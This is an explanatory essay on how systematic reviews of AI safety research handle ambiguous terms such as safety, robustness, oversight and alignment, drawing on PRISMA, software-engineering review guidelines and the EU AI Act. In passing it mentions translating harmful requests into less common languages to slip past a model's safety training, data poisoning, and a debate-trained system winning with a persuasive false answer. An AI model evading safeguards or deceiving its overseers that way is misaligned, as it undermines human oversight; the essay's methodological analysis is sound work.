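# Systematic Reviews of AI Safety Research and the Ambiguity of Its Core Terms

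## What a systematic review does and where ambiguous words interfere

A systematic review is a study of other studies. Reviewers settle a question and a method in advance, look for all the research that bears on the question, select studies by written rules and combine their findings. They also publish the procedure so that others can check or repeat it. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021), a widely used guideline for reporting such reviews, defines the method by its explicit, systematic procedure and its clearly formulated question.

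Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing harm, have adopted systematic reviews, and several appeared in 2026. These reviews rely on searches of bibliographic databases, which are catalogs of papers that match strings of letters regardless of what an author meant by them. "Alignment", "robustness", "oversight" and "safety" mean different things in law, engineering and machine learning, so a search for any of them returns papers on several subjects. It also misses papers that use another name for the intended subject.

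### From medicine to software engineering

Doctors have never had time to read everything on a treatment, so they rely on summaries. For most of the twentieth century, experts wrote these summaries and chose their own sources. Huth, who edited the *Annals of Internal Medicine* for two decades, recalls in *The dependence of medical practitioners on medical reviews* that the journal saw no need to question such experts about their methods. It once rejected a review of blood flow in the brain because an adviser had never heard of the author, and a more eminent journal then published it. In 1987 the physician Cynthia Mulrow examined medical review articles and found that all of them, to some degree, lacked the structure of a scientific argument, in which an author poses a question, presents the evidence and assesses its validity before concluding.

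A review's conclusion could depend on which studies it included. *History of evidence synthesis to assess treatment effects* (Clarke, 2015) describes a 1976 review of 29 studies on removing the tonsils and adenoids. Studies by ear, nose and throat specialists favored the operation by 12 to 0, while those by public health or pediatric specialists split 9 to 8. Researchers also had a statistical reason to pool small studies, which together can reveal an effect that none could detect alone. In 1979 the epidemiologist Archie Cochrane criticized his profession for having no organized, regularly updated summary of its randomized trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. The Cochrane Collaboration, founded in 1993 to produce such summaries, had 50 full reviews in 1995 and more than 6,000 in 2015.

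Software engineers adopted the method in the 2000s and had to alter it. Kitchenham (2007), in *Guidelines for performing Systematic Literature Reviews in Software Engineering*, combined three sets of medical guidelines with two social science textbooks, because the medical model fits software research poorly. Randomized trials are hard to run in software engineering, programmers usually know which technique they are using, and their skill affects the outcome. In one comparison, the field's research practices scored 0.83 for agreement with those of education and only 0.17 with those of clinical medicine, where 1 means perfect agreement. The guidelines allow for studies of very different designs. They recommend searching many databases, because none is complete, and reading a paper's conclusions as well as its abstract, because abstracts in the field are often too poor to judge by.

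Reviews of AI safety research have drawn on both traditions. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) followed the software engineering guidelines, while *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of how well safety training for language models works outside English, followed PRISMA.

### The stages of a review

Every later step of a review depends on its **question**. Kitchenham recommends splitting the question into population, intervention, comparison, outcome and context (PICOC). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) applies this scheme to safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough for its use. Its population is the literature on safety cases, and its context excludes general work on AI ethics or governance with no clear link to them. If a word in the question is ambiguous, team members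 can interpret the question differently while assuming they all agree on what it means.

The team writes its plan into a protocol, then begins the **search**. For each part of the question, it lists alternative words and joins them with OR. It then joins the lists with AND and runs the resulting query in several databases. If one of the words is ambiguous, the databases return papers that use it in any of its senses.

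In **screening**, reviewers apply the eligibility criteria, the written rules for what to include, to titles and abstracts and then to the full text of the remaining papers. If a word in the criteria is ambiguous, two careful screeners can apply the same rule and reach opposite decisions. For example, *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026) reviews "AI safety for youth" and covers the risks that AI poses to people under 18. A screener who took "AI safety" to mean keeping control of very capable systems would probably reject most of the papers it reviews.

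**Data extraction** means filling in the same form for every included paper, usually after assessing the paper's quality. An ambiguous word can put different properties in the same column. For example, "robustness" could mean accuracy under random noise in one row and resistance to deliberate attack in the next.

**Synthesis** combines the contents of the forms. Where studies measured the same thing, reviewers can pool the numbers in a meta-analysis; otherwise they use tables and prose. An ambiguous word can lead them to average different quantities because they share a name. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of failures in the safety evaluation of language models, does not pool results because its sources differ too much in their benchmarks and threat models (assumptions about what an attacker can do).

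The last stage is **reporting**. If the report leaves a word undefined, readers have to supply their own meaning and can apply the conclusion to something the reviewers never studied.

In practice, the order is less strict. Kitchenham expects teams to revise the question while they draft the protocol, and to test searches and criteria before the full review. A team that notices an ambiguous word in its question during a trial search can still fix it with little work, but fixing it after screening may mean starting again.

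### Recall and precision

A search string is the set of words and operators that reviewers enter in a database. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh joined a list of terms for AI and machine learning with AND to the group safe* OR robust* OR align*, then narrowed the search with words for the stages of a system's life. The asterisk marks truncation, which searches for a word stem with any ending, so safe* finds "safety", "safer" and "safest", but also "safeguard". Karimi, Pohl and colleagues (2010), in *Boolean versus ranked querying for biomedical systematic reviews*, warn that cutting a stem too short can greatly increase the number of results. For example, ali* would find "alignment" along with "alien" and "alimony".

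Recall and precision measure how well a search string performs. Recall, which medical researchers usually call sensitivity, is the share of all relevant papers that the search finds. Precision is the share of the papers it finds that are relevant.

Suppose 200 relevant papers exist, and a search returns 1,000 records, 150 of them relevant. Recall is 150/200, or 75%, and precision is 150/1,000, or 15%. To find some of the missing 50 papers, the team adds robust* to the search with OR. This brings in 3,000 more records. Twenty are relevant, and in the rest "robust" describes a statistical estimate, a supply chain or simply a good result. Recall rises to 85% and precision falls to 4.25%. Screeners had to check between six and seven records for each relevant paper in the original search, but they must check 150 for each of the 20 additional papers.

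Adding the same word with AND has the opposite effect. If 300 of the original 1,000 records contain it and 60 of those are relevant, precision improves a little, but most of the relevant papers drop out of the results.

| Search | Records | Relevant records | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original string | 1,000 | 150 | 75% | 15% |
| Original OR robust* | 4,000 | 170 | 85% | 4.25% |
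| Original AND robust* | 300 | 60 | 30% | 20% |

Medical reviewers accept very low precision for the sake of recall. Cochrane's conduct standards require them to maximize sensitivity (another term for recall) while "striving for reasonable precision". Karimi and colleagues estimate that perhaps 1% of the records found by a typical search are included in the review. They put the practical limit between 10,000 records, which a team might screen, and 100,000, which it almost certainly would not. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* kept 50 of about 1,500 papers, roughly 3%.

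The invented example supplies the figure of 200, but in a real review nobody knows how many relevant papers exist. Lagisz, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings*, point out that precision is easy to estimate because a team can screen a random 100 records and count the relevant ones, whereas recall depends on papers the team has not seen. Teams usually estimate recall with a test set, a collection of papers already known to be relevant, by measuring the share of these that the search finds. Lagisz and colleagues call this a benchmarking set, list a dozen other names for it, including "gold standard" and "seed studies", and complain that the confusion makes practical advice hard to find. Mistakes in the search also reduce recall. Salvador-Oliván, Marco-Cuenca and Arquero-Avilés (2019), in *Errors in search strategies used in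 systematic reviews*, found errors of some kind in 92.7% of the medical searches they examined.

### One word for several things, several words for one thing

Polysemy, when one word has several meanings, mainly reduces precision. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* included "alignment" and "multilingual" among its search terms. In safety research, alignment usually concerns making a model behave as people intend. In translation research, it often means matching the words of a sentence to their counterparts in another language. A paper on matching French words to Swahili ones fits both terms but has nothing to do with safety.

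Synonymy, the use of several words for one thing, lowers a search's recall. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, observe that safety researchers use "interpretability" where ethics researchers use "transparency", although both address the opacity of AI models. The two words are not exact synonyms, but a review of how people can understand a model's decisions would need to search for both.

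The papers that a search misses because they use a synonym are unlikely to be a random sample. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 conference papers by whether their vocabulary came from safety or from ethics, and found that about 83% of co-authorship links joined people on the same side. A search for "interpretability" alone would therefore tend to miss one community's work on the problem, much as a summary of the surgeons' studies would have left out the pediatricians' doubts.

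Reviewers can address synonymy by adding words with OR, but each new word brings its own other meanings. "Transparency" would recover the ethics papers, but also work on using AI to make government budgets more open. To address polysemy, reviewers can require a second word with AND or exclude one with NOT, but this drops relevant papers that use different wording. For example, a reviewer might add NOT translation to remove the translation papers. That would also remove studies in which researchers translate a harmful request into a less common language to get it past a model's safety training, and a review of safety in those languages needs these studies.

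Medical databases loosen this connection with a controlled vocabulary, a fixed list of subject terms that indexers assign to papers by topic. Karimi and colleagues show a search on acupuncture for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder that combines the official heading for the disorder with free-text words such as adhd and hyperkin$, where $ is that database's truncation symbol. The heading finds papers whatever name they use for the disorder, without also retrieving papers that use those names in other senses.

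### Mapping studies and expert surveys

Two other kinds of overview resemble the systematic review. A mapping study, close to what medicine calls a scoping review, counts and classifies the research on a broad subject without combining its results. Kitchenham recommends one when a topic is very broad or little evidence is likely to exist. The search terms are looser, and the output is mostly totals, categories and charts, which show where studies cluster and where there are hardly any. In an ordinary expert survey, the older form that Huth's journal used to publish, a specialist writes about the papers he or she considers important. *Systematic literature reviews in software engineering* describes this way of selecting literature as ad hoc.

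When ambiguous words bring an off-topic paper into a systematic review with a narrow question, the paper wastes time, but a close reading will usually remove it. In a mapping study the counts are the findings, so every off-topic paper that a quick classification misses changes the result. An expert survey hardly has this problem, because a specialist knows what colleagues mean by their terms. Its weakness is that readers cannot tell what the specialist left out, or why.

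### What PRISMA 2020 requires

Readers can make that check on a systematic review only if its authors disclose enough. PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic reviews and Meta-Analyses) is a 27-item checklist of what they should disclose. Authors who follow the 2020 version give the eligibility criteria, the date of each search and the full search string for every database, including any filters. They state how many people screened each record, whether those people worked independently and what software they used. They report the number of records at each step, usually in a flow diagram, and list the studies that seemed to qualify but were excluded, with reasons. Other items cover synthesis methods, the certainty of the evidence, departures from the protocol, funding and data availability.

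Page and colleagues stress that PRISMA covers only how to report a review. It doesn't explain how to conduct one, and they say nobody should use it to judge a review's quality. An AI safety review can therefore follow PRISMA closely even if its search string matched papers that use "alignment" in the wrong sense. The checklist includes items for defining the outcomes and other variables that reviewers extract, but no separate item for defining the terms in the review question.

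## What alignment, robustness, oversight and safety mean in different fields

PRISMA leaves authors to define the terms in their question, and for AI safety they can't just copy the definitions from the law. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems much as product safety law regulates toys or elevators, placing more duties on the makers of riskier products. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, lists 68 terms, including "deep fake", "sandbox plan" and "floating-point operation", but not safety, robustness, oversight or alignment. Amendments in 2026 added two definitions, both for sizes of company.

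Readers therefore have to infer what the four words mean in the Act from the articles that use them. Engineers and machine-learning researchers, by contrast, define the words in several ways, and a paper that fits one definition often falls outside another.

### Safety in engineering, law and machine learning

Engineers agree more on the meaning of safety than on the meanings of alignment, robustness or oversight. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises people who write standards, defines it almost identically as freedom from risk which is not tolerable. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) describes the dominant definition in industry as the state of being free from, or not causing, unacceptable risk of harm.

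Risk here combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Engineers can rarely eliminate it, so someone has to decide how much is acceptable, and this varies by industry and application. Harm means damage to human health, property or the environment. Damage to health includes death, burns and severe psychological trauma, and engineers also study the mental overload that makes a pilot slow to respond. Safety also depends on the setting, so a robot arm that is safe behind a fence may not be safe in a kitchen.

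EU product law follows the same pattern. ERA's *Safe product*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, reproduces the definition in the General Product Safety Regulation of 2023. In normal or reasonably foreseeable use, a safe product presents no risk, or "only the minimum risks compatible with the product's use", and those risks must be acceptable and consistent with a high level of consumer protection. The full regulation (EUR-Lex, 2026) covers any product that consumers are likely to use, even if the maker did not intend it for them. This definition is easier to apply to a product with one use. Nerlich (2024), in *AI safety*, contrasts a parachute, which only has to do one thing, with a language model, which can write a soothing letter to a sick relative or help someone plan blackmail.

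The AI Act also defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, but it repeatedly uses the phrase "health, safety or fundamental rights", which lists safety separately from the other two. Discrimination comes under fundamental rights. A "serious incident" under the Act can be a death, serious damage to property or a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights.

A study might test whether a hiring model rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men. The Act regulates this risk, but an engineer would not call it a safety study, and the Act's wording would class it as a matter of rights. Machine-learning researchers disagree about whether it is a safety study.

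*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) collects several definitions of AI safety. A 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which helped set the early technical agenda, was about "unintended and harmful behavior" resulting from poor design. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group, also restricts the field to unintended behavior and places it within machine learning. Wikipedia's broader definition covers misuse as well as accidents. It is unclear how much these definitions differ, because a chatbot that helps a criminal does what its user intended but not what its developer intended.

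Other descriptions cover only severe harms. A 2024 study of the AI safety community, which Fearnley and Habli quote, describes the community's members as generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events". That description excludes the hiring study, as well as a study of delivery robots that knock over pedestrians, which any safety engineer would include.

### Concept creep and a rival definition

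Fearnley and Habli attribute this range to concept creep, the psychologist Nick Haslam's 2016 term for the gradual widening of harm-related concepts. Bullying is one of Haslam's examples. In the 1970s the word referred to aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and directed at someone less powerful. Its meaning then widened vertically to include milder behavior, such as a single unintended act, and horizontally to include new kinds of behavior, such as harassment online or between adults at work.

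To show that safety has widened in the same way, Fearnley and Habli start from the engineering definition. Many researchers regard AI safety as an extension of safety science, and industrial standards already define safety. Fearnley and Habli then trace two horizontal extensions of this definition, one of which takes in systemic injustice. The discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain listed bias and disruption of labor markets as "societal harms", alongside misuse and loss of control. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and argued that only a sociotechnical approach, which studies technology together with the society around it, could limit the dangers of advanced AI.

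The other horizontal extension includes existential risk, the possibility that highly capable systems escape human control and cause extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilization. For example, the European Network for AI Safety describes the field as safeguarding humanity from "uncontrollable AI scenarios".

The vertical extension concerns health. Safety engineers counted trauma as a harm, but researchers now also count anxiety, loneliness and emotional dependence on a chatbot. Some have proposed adding mental health to safety benchmarks for language models, and others want those benchmarks to cover offensive language.

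Fearnley and Habli credit the wider meaning of "safety" with encouraging broader risk assessments, and they expect it to lead people who write safety cases to state which harms they have considered. They do not judge whether the change is progress, and they also link it to disputes within the field. After the 2023 summit, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "Pretty much all values under the sun".

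Their evidence is mostly quotations from recent papers, institutes and governments. These show that people now use the word in all these senses, but give little indication of when the usage changed. Reviewers could handle a change of meaning at a known date by treating older and newer papers differently, but most of the quotations date from 2023 or later, and the narrow and wide senses were in use at the same time. According to a footnote, some of the creep is a contrast between safety in general and AI safety in particular.

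Harding and Kirk-Giannini aim to choose a definition of AI safety rather than trace one. Under their "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. The harm doesn't have to be physical, large or in the future, so research on bias, privacy and misinformation qualifies on the same terms as research on AI-enabled terrorism.

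They suspect that many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, yet act on a narrower one. Following the philosopher Sally Haslanger, they distinguish a group's manifest concept, which its members believe they are applying, from its operative concept, which governs how they use the word. They argue that in practice researchers often reserve "AI safety" for catastrophic risks from future systems, or treat it as a branch of safety engineering. They prefer the wide definition because it would lead people to judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits, and would give researchers on social harms a place in political discussions of AI safety. The usual objection is that a label for everything means very little. Nerlich reports this worry about definitions that stretch from nuclear weapons to workforce skills.

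A review team can create the same mismatch if it writes the wide definition into its protocol but screens by the narrow one. The Safety Conception also depends on what a project is "aimed at", which an abstract may not reveal. If two laboratories ran the same experiment on blurred road signs, one to prevent crashes and the other to improve a benchmark score, only the first would count as doing AI safety research.

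### AI used for safety, and safety against attack

A camera system that detects forest fires is AI used for safety. The harm it prevents comes from the fire, so a paper introducing the system falls outside the Safety Conception, even if its abstract mentions AI and safety in the same sentence. A paper on how often the system misses fires comes closer to fitting the conception, because people who rely on the camera could die when it fails.

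The AI Act has one category, the "safety component", for both situations. Legislators rewrote its definition in July 2026, in EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), because the old wording risked classifying too many systems as high-risk. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or if its failure would endanger them. An AI system that stops elevator doors from closing on a passenger would qualify by its purpose. A system that assigns elevators to floors to shorten the wait would qualify only if its failure could injure somebody, because the regulation otherwise excludes AI used solely for efficiency or convenience.

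Engineers usually use "safety" to mean protection against accidents and "security" to mean protection against deliberate attacks. Machine-learning researchers often ignore this distinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's survey of research that reduces harm from AI, for example, includes red-teaming, in which testers pose as malicious users. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. A paper on preventing model theft is clearly about security. It is also about AI safety if the reviewer counts what the thieves might do with the model.

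### Robustness in statistics, engineering and machine learning

Statisticians call a method robust if a few extreme data points, or a slightly wrong assumption, barely affect the result. The numbers 2, 3, 3, 4 and 100 have a mean of 22.4 and a median of 3. If the 100 was a typing error for 5, correcting it reduces the mean to 3.4 but doesn't change the median, which is robust to this outlier.

In software engineering, robustness is a property of a working system. A 1990 glossary from the IEEE, an engineering association, defines it as the degree to which a system or component functions correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which matches the Act's requirements to technical tests, includes two methods from this tradition. Stress testing subjects a system to extreme loads or unusual cases, and chaos engineering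 introduces faults under realistic conditions to see whether the system can cope.

Machine-learning researchers call a model robust if its performance holds up when its data change. *Robust machine learning* (An, Zhao and Du, 2026) lists such changes as noisy or corrupted data, distribution shifts, and novel or adversarial inputs. In a distribution shift, the data a model receives in use differ from its training data, as when a hospital buys a new scanner. An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered to make the model fail, often so slightly that a person would not notice. A model can tolerate a lot of random noise and still fail on a tiny change that an attacker has chosen carefully. To test robustness to adversarial inputs, researchers first have to specify the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

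Even within healthcare, "robustness" covers many properties. In *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025) screened 6,920 records and included 274 that described some notion of robustness in a model for medical decisions. They extracted 526 combinations of medical specialty, data type, model type and robustness concept, and sorted the concepts into eight groups.

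| What the model is robust to | Example |
|---|---|
| Altered or noisy inputs | Someone rotates or blurs a scan |
| Missing data | Some of a patient's measurements are absent |
| Label noise | Experts disagree about the diagnoses in the training data |
| Imbalanced data | 11% of the patients died and 89% survived |
| Selection and extraction of features | The model relies on different genes in different subsets of the data |
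| Model specification and learning | Developers change the model's settings |
| External data and domain shift | The model meets emergency patients as well as planned admissions |
| Adversarial attacks | An attacker substitutes words in clinical notes to change the prediction |

Altered or noisy inputs were the most common concern, with 142 of the 526 combinations (27%). Imbalanced data was the least common, with 15 (3%). Adversarial attacks appeared only with deep learning models, making up 15% of those combinations and roughly 8% of all 526. A safety researcher who uses "robustness" to mean resistance to attack would therefore find most of these papers irrelevant.

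Balendran and colleagues excluded papers that used another sense of "robust", found in the term "doubly robust" estimator, because it has no counterpart outside causal analysis. Such an estimator measures cause and effect by combining two statistical models, and it still gives a sound estimate if one of them is wrong. They also excluded papers that described a model as robust without making the meaning clear.

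The eight groups partly reflect the team's choices. The search relied mainly on "robust", "noise" and "perturbation", and the team acknowledges that "stability", "resilience" or "reliability" might have found different studies. One reviewer derived the groups and refined them with a colleague. The search was also run in March 2023, too early for most work on large language models. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a later scoping review, covers that work and uses the practical criterion that a study must report the results of a robustness test and have something to compare them with.

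### Robustness in Article 15 of the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Its fourth paragraph covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Makers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, such as backup plans, and must guard against feedback loops in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. The fifth paragraph covers attempts by outsiders to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. These attacks include adversarial examples and data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data.

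Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) conclude in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Act treats unintended faults as robustness problems and attacks as cybersecurity problems. Ma and Liang (2022), whom Balendran and colleagues cite, propose a way to make neural networks that read electrocardiograms harder to fool with altered signals. Their title uses the term "adversarial robustness" for this, but under Nolte and colleagues' reading of the Act it is cybersecurity. Conversely, the Act and the IEEE glossary would both treat switching to a backup computer after a hardware failure as robustness, although few machine-learning researchers would.

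Other readers of Article 15 use "robustness" differently. In its discussion of misuse, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes robustness as a system's ability to keep operating as intended when people try to get around its safeguards. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* groups adversarial attacks, changes in the data and component failures under "technical robustness and safety". *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) traces the uncertainty to the Act, which leaves robustness "insufficiently specified".

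Nolte and colleagues' reading fits the text best. The position of adversarial examples in the fifth paragraph supports it, and so does Recital 76, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which describes cybersecurity as resilience against malicious third parties who try to change a system's behavior or performance. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) reproduces the recital in a set of questions for checking compliance.

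The choice of label could also affect what a maker has to prove. Under the 2026 amendments, a high-risk system that satisfies certain conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The amendments have no equivalent rule for robustness, so a maker could rely on this one for adversarial examples only if they are treated as a cybersecurity problem.

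Both paragraphs use the word "resilient", but this does not resolve the ambiguity. *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022), an engineering commentary on a draft of the Act, observed that the draft's concept of resilience excluded what engineers consider robustness, though the draft article as a whole covered what they traditionally mean by resilience. The draft paragraph on errors said that systems "shall be resilient", and the final version requires them to be "as resilient as possible". Regulators have not yet had to apply either paragraph. The 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

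### Oversight by operators, institutions and trainers

Under the AI Act, people carry out human oversight while a system is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. When a system identifies people remotely from their physical features, at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

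Human factors engineers, who study how people work with machines, have a similar idea called supervisory control. In the account associated with the engineer Thomas Sheridan, an operator gives a computer occasional instructions and monitors the results while the computer handles moment-to-moment control, as when a pilot sets an autopilot and watches the instruments. Researchers study what helps or hinders the operator, such as crowded cockpit displays that lead to lapses of attention. A study of how quickly pilots notice a failing autopilot counts as research on supervisory control even if the autopilot contains no AI. The Act would not apply to that autopilot, but anyone designing a system to meet Article 14 would have good reason to read the study.

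In politics and management, oversight usually means that an institution, such as a legislature, regulator, board or auditor, checks what an organization is doing, often with the power to demand documents or order changes. A paper on whether a government agency should license AI laboratories is about oversight in this sense, although it doesn't cover operators or stop buttons. The AI Act provides for institutional oversight too, but mostly under other names, such as "market surveillance".

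Machine-learning researchers use "scalable oversight" for a narrower problem. Harding and Kirk-Giannini define the term as research on techniques for supervising models whose capabilities or knowledge exceed those of the supervisor. Developers often train language models on human judgments of their outputs, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The method is useful because people can often recognize a good answer more easily than they can write one. It fails when the task is too hard for people to tell which answer is better.

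One proposed solution is debate. A model answers a question and defends its answer over several rounds against another system, often a copy of the same model. A human supervisor decides which system won, and the verdict is used as feedback on the original answer. Suppose a model reports that a program of 50,000 lines has no security flaw. The supervisor could not check the whole program, but might be able to judge an argument about the one line the challenger singles out. Debate depends on true answers being easier to defend than false ones, and a sufficiently persuasive system could win with a false one.

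Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for a supervisor who can understand the system and interpret its output correctly, whereas research on scalable oversight starts from cases where the supervisor cannot judge the output unaided. A stop button helps a maker meet Article 14 but contributes nothing to scalable oversight. A scalable oversight experiment that uses debate to improve a model's training would not show that anyone could interrupt the finished system.

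### Alignment with people, and alignment of other things

In AI safety research, alignment means agreement between an AI system's goals or behavior and what people want, but definitions differ on what the system should agree with. *AI Safety* (2024), which argues on philosophical grounds that safety measures can make AI more dangerous, refers to aligning AI's values or goals with ours. Harding and Kirk-Giannini write of alignment with human interests, and other researchers of alignment with the intentions of a user or developer. These definitions can conflict in practice. A model that helps a burglar plan a break-in follows its user's intentions but violates most people's values. A model that refuses to order cigarettes for a smoker may serve the smoker's interests but ignores the smoker's wishes.

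Some authors use alignment and safety almost interchangeably. In Wikipedia's definition, which Nerlich quotes, alignment is one part of AI safety, alongside monitoring systems for risks and making them reliable. An aligned system can still be unsafe. If a self-driving car's software gives the right priority to pedestrians but mistakes a child for a shadow, the car is unsafe because of a fault in its perception, not its goals.

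*Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen et al., 2024) systematically reviews how AI researchers use the term "alignment" in more than 400 papers dating from 2019 to early 2024. The papers come from human-computer interaction, natural language processing, machine learning and related areas. The review finds that the lack of a clear definition was hampering work across these fields, and it proposes a framework with two directions. Aligning AI to humans, the usual meaning, involves making systems produce the outcomes that people intend. Aligning humans to AI means helping people and society adjust to the technology. A course that teaches nurses when to distrust a diagnostic tool would count as alignment in this framework, but a reviewer who defined alignment by the goals of the AI would exclude it because the course doesn't change the tool.

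EU law occasionally uses "alignment" in the safety researchers' sense. Recital 110 of the AI Act mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks of general-purpose models. In the 2026 amendments, legislators used the word to mean regulatory alignment, or consistency between laws, when they set a deadline for new machinery rules to "ensure alignment" with the date on which other rules take effect.

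Several other fields use the word for things that have nothing to do with human intentions:

- **Sequence alignment:** biologists arrange strands of DNA or protein side by side to find the stretches that match.
- **Image alignment:** software shifts and rotates pictures until the same features overlap, for example in two scans of one patient.
- **Domain alignment:** machine-learning researchers adjust how a model represents data from two sources, so that what it learned from one also works on the other.
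- **Business alignment:** managers match a company's technology to its strategy.
- **Mechanical alignment:** engineers position wheels or shafts correctly in relation to each other.

Domain alignment is probably the easiest to confuse with alignment in the AI safety sense, because it comes from machine learning and deals with distribution shift. A paper on aligning data from two hospitals' scanners would belong in a review of robustness but not in a review of AI alignment.

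Authors also use "alignment" casually. In their abstract, Nolte and colleagues hope for "a better alignment between research and implementation efforts". Their paper, which has "robustness" in its title, is about AI regulation, not alignment in any technical sense.

### The four terms compared

| Term | Law, mainly the EU AI Act | Engineering | Machine learning | Other uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
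| **Safety** | No definition in the Act, which lists safety separately from fundamental rights; product law accepts minimal risks | Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment | From preventing unintended behavior to preventing any harm from AI, or only catastrophes | AI that protects people from other dangers, such as fires |
| **Robustness** | No definition in the Act; resilience to errors and faults, with attacks probably under cybersecurity | Correct functioning despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions | Stable performance under noise, distribution shift or adversarial inputs | In statistics, results that outliers or slightly wrong assumptions barely affect |
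| **Oversight** | People who can understand, override and stop a system during use | Supervisory control of an automatic system by an operator | Supervision of models that are more capable than their supervisors | Checks on an organization by a legislature, regulator or board |
| **Alignment** | Usually consistency between rules; occasionally agreement with human intent | Correct positioning of parts | Agreement of AI with human intentions, values or interests; also the matching of data from different sources | Matching of DNA sequences, or of technology to business strategy |

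## Turning an ambiguous term into a question and eligibility criteria

A team reviewing research on oversight has to decide which of these senses it means before it can search. Medical reviewers make such decisions by splitting the question into parts and defining each one.

### PICO and PICOC

The parts of a review question are population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO). *Determining the scope of the review and the questions it will address* (Thomas, Kneale and colleagues, 2024), a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, gives an example in which the population is elderly people who have already had a stroke, the intervention is aspirin and the outcome is another stroke. The comparison might be a placebo.

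Reviewers use PICO at three levels. The PICO of the whole review determines which studies they include, and a separate PICO for each synthesis determines which of those studies they combine. Each study also has its own PICO, which describes what its researchers investigated, whatever they called it.

Kitchenham took the extra C in PICOC, which stands for context, from a social science textbook by Mark Petticrew and Helen Roberts. Context covers whether a study took place in a company or a university, who took part and how large their tasks were. It matters in software engineering because many experiments test students on small tasks, and professionals on large projects may behave differently.

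### What an ambiguous word does in each part

An ambiguous word in the definition of a review's population can determine the answer in advance. Suppose a review asks how often aligned language models deceive their users. If "aligned" means that developers trained the model on human feedback, the rate could be high or low. If it means that the model behaves as people intend, the definition excludes most deceptive models, so the rate will be close to zero.

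If a review defines its **intervention** only as "oversight", it could combine studies of stop buttons with studies of regulators. An average of their results would be of little use to a hospital or a government.

The **comparison** can be ambiguous even when it looks obvious. Kitchenham warns that "not using the intervention" is an inadequate description, because people who use a new technique have usually had training that others lack. "Without human oversight" could mean that the AI works alone or that a person works without AI. A doctor who checks an AI's reading of a scan might do better than the AI alone but worse than a doctor alone, so the same oversight would look helpful in one review and harmful in another. Normal practice also changes over time. Thomas and colleagues describe a review of programs to help pregnant women stop smoking, in which the "usual care" in recent studies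 matched the interventions tested in older studies.

In the **outcome**, "safer" could mean fewer injuries, fewer discriminatory decisions or fewer harmful answers on a benchmark. Benchmark scores are surrogate measures, which stand in for the result people care about. Kitchenham cautions against relying on surrogate measures in software research, where engineers may count the defects found in testing to measure quality.

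If a review defines its context as "high-risk settings", a reader who knows the AI Act would include recruitment, but an engineer might include only aviation and surgery.

Even a term with a clear meaning can play different roles in a review question. Nascimento, Vismari and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Literature Review about the impact of Artificial Intelligence*, asked how AI affects the safety of autonomous vehicles. They classified 48 papers as presenting AI as a way to reduce risk and 11 as presenting it as a source of risk. Twenty-one of the 48 were about sensors and perception, such as better ways to detect pedestrians. AI is the intervention in those papers, but in papers on how to test an AI driver it is part of the population. The counts reflect what researchers chose to work on, so they can't show whether AI makes driving safer, which would require a comparison with human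 drivers.

### Labels and properties

Reviewers can write a criterion in two ways. A label-based criterion includes papers that use a particular term, for example papers that call their method human oversight. A property-based criterion includes papers about things with a particular feature, for example systems that a person can stop while they are running.

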